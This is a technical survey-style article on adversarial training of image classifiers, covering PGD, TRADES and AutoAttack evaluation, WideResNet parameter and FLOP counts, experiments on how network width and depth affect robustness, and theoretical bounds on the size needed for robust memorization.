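# Network width, depth and capacity requirements of adversarially trained models

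## Adversarial training and the ways to measure a network's size

Adversarial training is a method of making a neural network harder to fool. Instead of fitting the network to its training examples as they are, it first alters each example, within a fixed limit, to make the network's error as large as possible, and then fits the network to the altered version. Most research on the method concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a list of classes. The method is slow and tends to reduce accuracy somewhat on unaltered pictures, and researchers have held since 2017 that it requires larger networks than ordinary training does. "Larger" can mean several things, such as more layers or more channels in each layer, and two networks with the same number of weights can differ widely in how much arithmetic they need.

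This research often uses three image datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs. Theorists write n for the number of training points, d for the number of values in each input, and P for the number of a network's parameters, the weights that training adjusts. For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

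### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a carefully chosen change to an input, too small to see, could switch a network's answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a fast way to produce such inputs and used them as training data.

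Because "too slight to see" is hard to define, researchers use a number instead, called the perturbation budget, ε. The usual budget limits the change to each value in the picture (the ℓ∞ norm). With ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, each of a picture's 3,072 values, on their usual scale of 0 to 255, may change by at most 8, and all of them may change at once. Other common budgets are 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale of 0 to 1, and 4/255 for ImageNet. Some studies instead limit the total Euclidean length of the change (the ℓ2 norm), and those budgets are not on the same scale as ℓ∞ budgets. An adversarial example is any valid picture that lies within ε of a correctly classified one and that the network puts in a different class.

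### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem nested inside another, and later work has kept their form:

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation. The loss L grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss on this picture while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss small. If the trainer could push the whole expression close to zero, no allowed perturbation would fool the network on those pictures.

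Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). One round of PGD training works as follows.

1. Take a batch of training pictures, say 128, and add a random perturbation within ±ε to each.
2. Run the network on the perturbed pictures, compute the loss, and work backwards to find the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The weights stay fixed.
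3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss: δ ← δ + α · sign(gradient).
4. Clip any part of δ that has gone beyond ±ε back to the limit. This is the "projection". Then return to step 2, for a set number of repetitions.
5. Compute the loss on the final perturbed pictures, and this time follow the gradient with respect to the weights, downhill, to update the network.

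For example, a colour value of 100 with a budget of 8 can rise to at most 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, steps of 2 take it to 105, 107 and then 109, which clipping reduces to 108. The same procedure changes the other 3,071 values in the picture at the same time.

Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 for CIFAR-10 and 40 steps of size 0.01 for MNIST. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used 10 steps in training and 20 in testing, a common choice known as PGD-10 and PGD-20. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

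Step 5 needs justification because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the inner maximum gives a valid downhill direction for the whole nested problem. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because real networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but in practice the loss still goes down.

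The price is time. Ten inner steps mean ten extra passes forwards and backwards through the network for every update of the weights.

### TRADES and the weight λ

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the observation that an attacker can win in two ways. Either the network was wrong about the original picture already, or it was right but the picture lies so close to a boundary between classes that an allowed change carries it across. The robust error is exactly the sum of those two shares. Their method, TRADES, gives each its own term in the loss:

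L(f(x), y) + λ · [ the maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unperturbed picture. In the second, f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the list for the perturbed picture departs from the list for the original. The correct label y does not appear in this second term. It penalizes a change of prediction, whether or not the prediction was right. (The attack needs a small nudge of random noise to get going, since the divergence is zero at the original picture and so is its gradient.)

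The regularization weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. An artificial example from the same paper shows the resulting trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A line is divided into segments of length ε, labelled alternately 0 and 1. A classifier that matches these labels makes no errors on unperturbed points, but every point is close enough to a boundary for an attacker to change the prediction. A classifier that always predicts 1 is wrong half the time, and an attacker can't make it any worse. Raising λ moves the solution away from the first classifier and towards the second. The conflict is much less severe in real data, but changing λ shifts the solution in the same direction.

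Papers differ in how they use λ. Zhang and colleagues divided by λ where the formula above multiplies, and they compared two settings, 1/λ = 1 and 1/λ = 6, with other defences on CIFAR-10. *SORA* (2026) keeps the division and calls the multiplier β, so its β = 6 is the same as 1/λ = 6. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) multiply by λ in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, so they write this setting as λ = 6. From here on, λ is the multiplier, so a larger λ puts more weight on perturbation stability, the share of inputs whose predicted class stays the same under every allowed perturbation.

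### Measuring robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack, and it must be reported with the attack used. An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the search missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack lowers that bound. Mądry and colleagues measured one CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy at 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

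Running PGD for more steps does not always make the attack stronger. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the loss it maximizes, usually cross-entropy. Cross-entropy goes flat when a network is almost certain of its answer. Multiplying all the network's raw outputs by 1,000 leaves every decision unchanged, but it can make the gradient round to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The network then looks robust only because PGD cannot search it effectively. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) lists this effect, called gradient masking, among the reasons for the attack that Croce and Hein built in response.

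That attack, AutoAttack, runs four searches on each picture. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these maximizes a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the network's outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients; it tries random changes and keeps those that help. A picture counts as robust only if all four fail.

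Subtracting a few points from a PGD accuracy does not reliably give the AutoAttack accuracy. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, the drop was often between three and five points for networks trained with plain adversarial training or TRADES. Across all the defences they tested on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, however, the gap between the accuracy first reported, mostly under PGD or a weaker attack, and the accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from almost nothing to 40 points. Rankings also changed, with one network falling from a reported 68.7% to 36.5% and another only from 62.5% to 59.5%. A PGD figure from one study and an AutoAttack figure from another therefore cannot show which network is more robust. That comparison needs the same attack, the same ε and the same test images.

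AutoAttack has since become the usual test. RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used benchmark in the field, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Many papers, including *Generalist++* (2025), also report accuracy under PGD-20.

It also matters when training stops. In robust overfitting, the loss on perturbed training images keeps falling past a certain point in adversarial training, while the loss on perturbed test images rises. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the pattern in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. The standard precaution is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that did best on held-out perturbed images instead of the last one.

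### WideResNets

*Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced the family of networks used in most experiments on size and robustness. The basic part of these networks is the 3×3 convolution. The network represents an image as a stack of maps, called channels, each recording where some feature occurs. The convolution slides a 3×3 window over the stack and computes each new channel from the values of all the old channels within the window.

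Two such convolutions in a row make up a residual block. The block adds their result to its input x, so its output is x + F(x), where F is the two convolutions. If F(x) is zero, the input passes through unchanged, which makes deep stacks of blocks much easier to train.

The blocks come in three stages, with maps of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8. The stages have 16, 32 and 64 channels, each multiplied by a widening factor k. After the third stage, the network averages each map to a single number, and a final layer turns these numbers into class scores.

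A name such as WRN-34-10 gives the depth, then the widening factor. With k = 10, the three stages have 160, 320 and 640 channels. The depth of 34 is the number of convolutional layers. Huang and colleagues count 30 in the blocks (three stages of five blocks, with two convolutions per block) and four more that every network in the family has. One of the four is at the entrance, and the other three adjust the number of channels on the bypass at the start of each stage. Depth is therefore 6 × blocks per stage + 4, so WRN-28-10 has four blocks per stage and WRN-70-16 has eleven. Some studies instead count depth in blocks and list each stage separately, which gives WRN-34-10 depths of 5-5-5 and widths of 10-10-10.

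### Counting parameters and FLOPs

A 3×3 convolution with w input channels and w output channels has 3 × 3 × w × w = 9w² weights. It applies all of them at every position of an r×r map, so one pass takes 9w²r² multiplications, each with an addition. In *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling*, Dollár, Singh and Girshick (2021) count each multiply-and-add pair as one FLOP, which is a common convention, though some authors count two.

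In the first stage of WRN-34-10, w = 160 and r = 32, so one convolution has 9 × 160 × 160 = 230,400 weights and requires about 236 million FLOPs.

- Double the width to 320 channels and the weights become 9 × 320 × 320 = 921,600, at a cost of about 944 million FLOPs. Both have gone up fourfold, because each layer now has twice as many channels coming in as well as twice as many going out.
- Double the depth, by putting a second 160-channel convolution after the first, and the totals are 460,800 weights and about 472 million FLOPs. Both have doubled.

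These ratios are only approximate for a whole network, because a few parts, such as the three input colour channels, don't grow with the rest.

The resolution r appears in the FLOP count and not in the parameter count. The same small set of weights slides over the map however large the map is. In WRN-34-10 this has an odd consequence:

| Stage | Map size | Channels | Weights in one convolution | FLOPs for one convolution |
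|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32×32 | 160 | 230,400 | 236 million |
| 2 | 16×16 | 320 | 921,600 | 236 million |
| 3 | 8×8 | 640 | 3,686,400 | 236 million |

The three stages do equal amounts of arithmetic, but the third holds about 35 million of the network's roughly 46 million parameters. The network applies each first-stage weight at 1,024 positions and each third-stage weight at only 64, so each first-stage weight requires sixteen times as much arithmetic.

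Moving channels from one stage to another can therefore change the FLOPs a great deal without changing the parameter count. For example, a convolution with 160 channels in the first stage and one with 640 in the third together have 3.9 million weights and use 472 million FLOPs. Swapping their widths leaves the total at 3.9 million weights but raises the FLOPs to 3.8 billion, eight times as many. The effect is smaller in actual designs. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) lists WRN-34-12 with 66.5 million parameters and 9.6 billion FLOPs. It also lists WRN-34-R, a variant with fewer channels in the last stage and more in the earlier ones, with 68.1 million parameters and 19.1 billion FLOPs. The two are similar in parameter count but differ about twofold in FLOPs, so a comparison "at equal size" has to specify which measure it uses.

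A network's capacity is how complicated a function it can represent. Neither count measures capacity exactly, and most studies use the number of parameters as a stand-in.

### The Lipschitz constant

Much of the theory depends on how steep a network's function is. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. For f(x) = 3x, the ratio is 3 everywhere, so the constant is 3. For f(x) = x² on the interval from 0 to 1, the slope rises from 0 to 2, so the constant is 2. Over the whole number line, x² has no finite constant because its slope grows without bound.

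A local Lipschitz constant is measured only in the neighbourhood of one input. Within 0.1 of x = 0.5, the slope of x² runs from 0.8 to 1.2, so the local constant there is 1.2.

The local Lipschitz constant affects robustness because it limits how much a small change to the input can change the score. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" whenever its score is above zero, and its score at some input is 0.6. If the local constant is 3, moving the input by 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.3, so the output is still "yes". An attacker would need to move the input by at least 0.2 to change the output. A low constant is not useful by itself, because a function that gives every input the same score has a constant of zero but cannot distinguish between classes.

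With thousands of inputs, the slope becomes a gradient. When the budget limits the change to each pixel value, the steepness is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large one. Wu and colleagues apply the same bound to the loss, which an attacker with a budget of ε can raise by at most ε times its local Lipschitz constant.

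## The first capacity experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The belief that adversarial training needs a larger network comes from a few experiments in 2016 and 2017, whose findings other researchers began to qualify almost immediately. The experiments all predate AutoAttack, so a modern attack would probably lower the robust accuracies they reported.

### Inception v3 with more and fewer filters

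Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended adversarial training to ImageNet, using the convolutional network Inception v3. Half the images in each training batch were adversarial. The researchers made these with a single step, as in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), but towards the class that the network rated least likely instead of away from the correct one. They kept the correct label out of the attack to avoid a problem they called label leaking. A single step computed from the correct label leaves a regular pattern in the image, and the network had learned to infer the label from that pattern. As a result, when they trained and tested with plain FGSM, the network scored 88.7% on images perturbed by 8/255 and only 76.6% on clean ones.

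They first compared Inception v3 with a deeper version that had two extra blocks. On images perturbed by up to 8/255, the deeper network scored 75.6% and the original 74.5%. Adversarial training also reduced the deeper network's clean accuracy slightly less, by 0.6 points instead of 0.8. Because the extra blocks changed several things about the architecture at once, the researchers then kept the architecture fixed and changed only the number of filters in each convolution, from half the usual number to double. (A filter is the set of weights that computes one output channel, so this changes the width.) At each size they trained one network with adversarial examples and one without.

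Clean accuracy rose with size in every case, so the researchers measured robustness as the ratio of accuracy on perturbed images to accuracy on clean ones. With adversarial training, this ratio rose steadily with size and came close to 1 at double width. Without adversarial training, it peaked at an intermediate size and then fell. The researchers thought the largest networks might have begun to overfit.

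Those ratios near 1 are for one-step attacks, and training on one-step examples gave almost no protection against iterative attacks. The adversarially trained Inception v3 scored 3.0% under an iterative version of the least-likely-class attack at 8/255, while an ordinary one scored 1.8%. Larger networks still tended to do better against iterative attacks, with some exceptions, but none came near a ratio of 1. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but it didn't help. They suggested that much larger networks might be needed for it to work.

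### A line that separates points but not boxes

A year later, Mądry and colleagues successfully trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 models against an iterative attack and gave a geometric reason why such training should need more capacity. Their drawing shows a set of points that a straight line can separate, then the same points with a box around each.

Suppose class A has two points, at (0, 1) and (4, 1), and class B has one, at (2, 0). A horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.7, each point becomes a square with sides of 1.4, and a robust classifier has to give the whole square one label. The three squares don't overlap, so a robust classifier exists, but it can't be a straight line. The points (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.5) lie in class A's squares, while their midpoint, (2, 0.5), lies in class B's. Any line that has the first two points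 on one side has the midpoint on that side too. A robust boundary must therefore rise over B's square and come down again, and a function with that bend takes more parameters than a straight line.

The drawing illustrates the argument but proves nothing about real images, and it doesn't show how many more parameters a network needs, a question later theorems address. Measurements of real boundaries are harder to interpret. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 the boundary lies further from the images after adversarial training, and that the adversarially trained network's boundary curves more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. This difference in curvature would fit the drawing, since the usual MNIST budget is about ten times as large and bigger boxes force sharper bends. But a comparison between two datasets can't establish that adversarial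 training caused the bending.

### Doubling the network on MNIST

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny network that had one convolutional layer of 2 filters, another of 4, and a fully connected layer of 64 units, then repeatedly doubled all three numbers. They trained each network separately on clean images, FGSM examples and PGD examples, with ε = 0.3. Four doublings give 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units, which is the network they used for their main MNIST result of 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 random restarts.

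When trained against PGD, the smallest networks predicted the same class for every image, although they could learn to classify digits accurately from clean images. Larger networks did not fail this way, and the loss on adversarial examples kept falling as the networks grew.

Training can settle on this useless solution because it minimises only the worst-case loss. A network that ignores the image and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10 has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, and no attacker can raise it. If a small network classifies clean images well but an attacker can push most of them to a confident wrong answer, its worst-case loss is above 2.3, so ignoring the image gives a lower loss.

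Mądry and colleagues blamed the collapse on lack of capacity. Later experiments suggest that this is only partly right, because a small network can represent a robust classifier that training fails to find. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a small MNIST network against PGD from scratch and got 11.35% accuracy, both clean and adversarial. This is the score for always answering "1", since 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits are 1s. They then took a network four times as wide and removed filters during adversarial training until it was the size of the small one. The pruned network reached 96.22% clean accuracy and 89.41% adversarial accuracy. Training the small network alone, starting from weights inherited from the large one's initialization, did not make it both accurate and robust. The extra width seems to have been necessary,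 but mainly for finding the robust classifier.

Mądry and colleagues inspected the first layer of their robust MNIST network and found that only 3 of the 32 filters were in use, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter rescales the image and sets every pixel below some threshold to zero. If the threshold is high enough, an attacker can brighten a black pixel by 0.3 without changing the next layer's input. Thresholding suits MNIST because most of its pixels are close to pure black or pure white. When the researchers built such features into networks by hand and did not train them adversarially, PGD fooled the networks on every test image.

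There is also evidence that the training procedure contributes to the collapse. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that, with a large enough budget, a linear classifier minimizes its adversarial loss when all its weights are zero, which makes it a constant classifier. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, but in their experiments large budgets made it harder for deep networks to move away from their poor starting point, and some runs ended in a constant classifier. They addressed this by starting with a small budget, raising it gradually and then varying it in cycles.

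*Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) reran the MNIST series with a milder form of adversarial training, which does not perturb images that the network already misclassifies. None of its networks collapsed at the size where Mądry and colleagues had started. At half that size, with 1 and 2 filters, only one setting of the method led to collapse. Avoiding collapse is much easier than being robust, but these results make the original collapse weak evidence about how many parameters a robust classifier needs.

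### Ten times the width on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared only two sizes, a ResNet and a version with layers ten times wider. A 3×3 convolution with w input and w output channels has 9w² weights, so each convolution in the wide network has about a hundred times as many. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

| Network | Trained on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
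|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Wide | clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Narrow | FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Wide | FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM rows again show label leaking, with higher accuracy on perturbed images than on clean ones and no resistance to PGD. Extra width did not change this.

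Among the networks trained on PGD examples, the wide one is better on every measure, but most of the improvement is in clean accuracy, which rises by 7.9 points, compared with 2.1 points under PGD-20. For networks trained on clean images, the same increase in width adds only 2.5 points of clean accuracy. Judging by these figures, the extra capacity mainly recovered accuracy lost to adversarial training.

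The wide network is slightly less robust than the narrow one by the ratio that Kurakin and colleagues used. Its PGD-20 accuracy is 52% of its clean accuracy, compared with 55% for the narrow network. Which network counts as more robust therefore depends on whether one considers all test images or only those each network classifies correctly without an attack. The choice of measure also matters for transferred attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on an independently trained copy of the network. Accuracy under these attacks rises from 57.7% to 64.2% with width, but only from 73% to 74% as a share of clean accuracy.

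*What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) also finds a similar pattern in a later comparison. A small ResNet-20 reached 76.67% clean accuracy and 43.12% accuracy under PGD-20, while WRN-34-10 reached 85.85% and 44.45%. WRN-34-10 was therefore 9.2 points higher on clean accuracy but 1.3 points higher on robust accuracy. EfficientNet, a different design, had the highest PGD-20 accuracy of the four networks tested, 45.41%, with slightly lower clean accuracy than ResNet-20. Differences of one or two points are also smaller than the usual drop from PGD to AutoAttack, so neither comparison establishes how much width adds to robustness.

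### Training robustness and test robustness

Mądry and colleagues also observed that larger networks reach a lower loss on adversarial examples. However, a network can lower this loss on its training images without becoming more robust on new ones. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) measured the two separately in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. They trained MNIST networks at six widths, with width 1 matching the 32 and 64 filters of Mądry and colleagues' main network, and tested them with 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.3.

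| Width | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 86.9% | 87.1% |
| 1/4 | 90.8% | 89.9% |
| 1/2 | 97.9% | 95.2% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 94.9% |

The two columns rise together up to half width. Beyond that, extra capacity improves the fit to the training images, but test robustness stays at about 95%.

On CIFAR-10, with a 28-layer WideResNet under 10-step PGD, robust accuracy on training and test images diverged much more. As the widening factor rose from 0.25 to 1 to 4, robust training accuracy climbed from 32.4% to 50.4% to 90.3%. Robust test accuracy rose from 35.0% to 45.5%, then fell to 43.2%, even though clean test accuracy rose from 78.4% to 85.4% between the last two widths. Ding and colleagues trained for a fixed 80,000 steps, a year before Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting, so early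 stopping might have reduced that fall. Adding training images helped, with no sign of levelling off, which suggests that the widest network was short of data.

The width a network needed also depended on the images. Ding and colleagues made one version of MNIST with every pixel rounded to black or white, and others with blurred strokes, so that more pixels were intermediate greys. The digits remained easy to recognize, and even at one-eighth width ordinary training reached about 98% or more on the original and blurred versions. Robust accuracy at that width was 94.5% on the black-and-white digits but 66.2% on a fairly blurred set, where it reached 89.6% only at full width. A plausible reason, based on the boundary picture, is that grey pixels leave less room between the boxes.

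On MNIST, the gap between training and test accuracy need not widen much as networks grow. *Concave Certificates* (2026) adversarially trained convolutional networks on only 1,000 MNIST images, and the gap did not grow sharply with width or depth. Even in Ding and colleagues' MNIST results, the gap was only about five points at the largest size.

### Width and depth with guaranteed robustness

All of these figures come from attacks, which can miss adversarial examples. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) instead calculates an upper bound on the loss that any perturbation within the budget could cause, and trains networks to lower that bound. The robust error it reports is also an upper bound, so no attack within the budget can produce a higher error.

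On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the width experiments started with a network that had convolutional layers of 4 and 8 filters and 128 fully connected units, and doubled its width four times. The guaranteed robust error fell from 6.51% to 5.46%, 4.94% and 4.79%, then rose to 5.27% at sixteen times the original width. The paper attributes the rise to overfitting. A separate series increased depth from one to three convolutional layers at each of two filter counts, and the error fell from 5.28% to 4.37% to 4.20%. Only three depths were tested, so it is unclear whether the error would also start to rise in deeper networks.

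Larger networks had lower guaranteed error at small perturbation budgets but higher error at large ones. On MNIST, using about twelve times as many parameters lowered the guaranteed error from 4.99% to 3.67% at ε = 0.1, but raised it from 43.10% to 45.66% at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a similar increase in size lowered it from 52.75% to 46.59% at ε = 2/255, but raised it from 79.25% to 83.43% at ε = 8/255. We would expect the opposite from the boundary picture, since larger boxes should require more capacity.

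The training method probably explains this reversal. Wong and colleagues note that the guaranteed limit includes a penalty on the weights, which grows in proportion to ε and often drives whole filters to exactly zero. A larger network trained this way may leave much of its capacity unused, so the reversal may not apply to robust classifiers in general.

### Width without adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues also reported that greater capacity improves robustness even without adversarial training, but their table gives this limited support. For networks trained on clean images, the extra width added 5.2 points of accuracy under FGSM and 2.7 under PGD-20, where the wide network still scored only 3.5%.

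In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) trained networks of increasing width on only clean images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They then attacked the images that each network classified correctly. The wider networks were more robust to FGSM and PGD but less robust to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss to search for a small successful perturbation.

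The likely reason is gradient masking of the kind that makes PGD fail on very confident networks. Sun and colleagues found that the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shrank as width increased. They concluded that added capacity alone does not provide real robustness. Their Carlini–Wagner attack complicates the comparison because it differed from the usual PGD attack both in its loss and in measuring perturbations by Euclidean length.

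Carlini–Wagner attacks give inconsistent results on adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss against their wide CIFAR-10 network and measured 46.8% accuracy, close to its 45.8% under PGD-20, so its robustness did not depend on PGD's usual loss. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* reports only 26.58% for WRN-34-10 under a 20-step Carlini–Wagner attack, well below the 39.78% it reports for the much smaller ResNet-20. Two networks of such similar width and training should not differ by 20 points, and the gap may come from how each group set up the attack.

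## How many parameters robust fitting of training data requires

Mądry and colleagues' drawing of points and boxes does not show how many more parameters a robust network needs. Since 2019, theorists have worked out numbers for a simpler problem, which they call robust memorization. They ignore test images and ask how large a network must be to correctly label every training point and everything within a set radius of it.

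The networks in these theorems are simpler than a WideResNet. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero (the ReLU function). A network's width is the number of units in its widest hidden layer, meaning a layer between the input and the output. Most of the results are rates of growth such as √n, which omit constant multipliers and factors that grow like log n. Substituting real values of n and d therefore helps compare the bounds but doesn't predict the size of an actual network.

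### The robustness ratio

The difficulty of robust fitting depends on how far apart the classes are. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, measure this with the robustness ratio, ρ. The network must predict each training point's label correctly everywhere within a radius μ of that point, and ρ is μ divided by half the smallest distance between any two training points with different labels.

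At ρ = 0 the task is ordinary memorization. At ρ = 1 the balls around the two closest points from different classes touch, and a ReLU network can't give them different labels because its output is continuous. Above 1 the balls overlap, so no classifier can succeed. In the earlier example, with class A at (0, 1) and (4, 1) and class B at (2, 0), the classes are 2 apart, measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.7, ρ is 0.7 divided by half that distance, or 0.7.

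The radius and the distance matter only through their ratio. Suppose a network robustly memorizes a set of images with pixel values between 0 and 1. If someone multiplies all the pixel values and the radius by 255, dividing the first layer's weights by 255 gives a network that robustly memorizes the new images with the same number of parameters.

### Memorizing without robustness

Ordinary memorization takes few parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that √n + d parameters are enough for any n points in d dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, provided that the points aren't extremely close together or far from the origin. Their network is only 12 units wide but has roughly √n layers.

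1. The first layer computes a single weighted sum of the input, which places every training point somewhere on a line. With the right weights, any two points land at least 2 apart.
2. The construction cuts the line into about √n stretches with about √n points in each. For each stretch, the network holds two very long whole numbers among its weights. One strings together the positions of the points, and the other strings together their labels.
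3. Given an input, the network retrieves the two numbers for its stretch. It extracts the positions one by one until it reaches a match, and outputs the label from the same place in the other number.

In decimal digits, a stretch with points at 12, 31 and 47 and labels 3, 1 and 7 would have the number 123147 for its points and 317 for its labels. Making these numbers longer reduces the number of parameters, but some weights then need about √n bits.

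For CIFAR-10, √n is about 224, while d, the number of pixel values in an image, is 3,072. A network that uses every pixel value needs at least one weight for each.

Step 1 makes this network fragile. Projecting points from d dimensions onto a randomly chosen line typically shrinks the distances between them by a factor of about √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10, but a ball of radius μ becomes an interval that still extends μ to each side. Unless μ is tiny, intervals from different classes overlap, and no later layer can separate two inputs that the first layer maps to the same value.

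### A lower bound from counting labellings

The first lower bounds for robust memorization use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of capacity. The VC dimension of a type of classifier is the largest number of points, in some arrangement, that it can label in every possible way using two labels. For straight lines in a plane, it is 3, because a line can split three points in a triangle in any way, but any four points have some labeling that no line can produce.

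A ReLU network with P parameters has a VC dimension of at most about P². To memorize every set of n points, it needs a VC dimension of at least n, so P must be at least about √n. The construction by Vardi and colleagues therefore can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that robust memorization requires a much larger VC dimension, about nd/2. The proof takes a network that can, with suitable weights, robustly memorize any n points whose balls of radius μ don't overlap, and uses this ability to label far more than n points.

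1. Choose n/2 centres that are far apart compared with μ. Around each centre, place d points, with the j-th point a tiny distance from the centre along the j-th coordinate. This gives nd/2 points.
2. Label each point plus or minus, in any pattern.
3. Within each cluster, a flat surface through the centre separates the plus points from the minus points.
4. A ball of radius μ is almost flat at the scale of a cluster. One ball can therefore sit on the plus side of the surface and contain all the plus points, while another sits on the minus side and contains all the minus points.
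5. The centres of these balls, two for each cluster, form a dataset of n points. By assumption, some choice of weights gives every ball its correct label, and this also labels all nd/2 of the small points correctly.
6. The pattern in step 2 was arbitrary, so the network can produce every labelling of nd/2 points.

For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, 50,000 balls determine the labels of 76.8 million points. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) combined this result with the P² limit. If P² must be at least about nd, P must be at least about √(nd). For CIFAR-10, that is about 12,400, or 55 times √n.

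This bound applies only when ρ is close to 1, because in step 4 the two balls of a cluster lie on either side of a surface with almost no gap between them. Kim and colleagues found that the √(nd) bound holds for ρ ≥ √(1 − 1/d), which is about 0.9998 for CIFAR-10. For smaller ρ, their version of the argument gives √(n/(1 − ρ²)), which for CIFAR-10 is about 258 at ρ = 0.5 and 513 at ρ = 0.9. So over most of the range of ρ, counting labellings barely distinguishes robust memorization from ordinary memorization.

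Gao and colleagues concluded from their theorem that robust networks need to be wider in some sense. The theorem doesn't show that width in particular is needed, because adding layers also raises a network's VC dimension. The case for width comes from later work on the first layer.

### Networks that succeed on every dataset

Researchers prove upper bounds by showing how to build a network that robustly fits any given training set. Li and colleagues built one with about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, for two classes and ρ below 1/2.

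Their network has a small sub-network for each training point of the positive class. Each sub-network approximates the squared distance from the input to its point and converts it to a score, which is above 3/4 inside the point's ball and below 1/(2n) beyond a somewhat larger radius. The full network adds up the scores, multiplies by 4 and subtracts 5/2. Inside a positive ball, the result is at least 4 × 3/4 − 5/2 = 1/2. Inside a negative ball, every score is below 1/(2n), so even n scores add up to less than 1/2, and the result is below 4 × 1/2 − 5/2 = −1/2. A squared distance takes one squaring for each coordinate, so each sub-network needs about d weights, and n of them need about nd.

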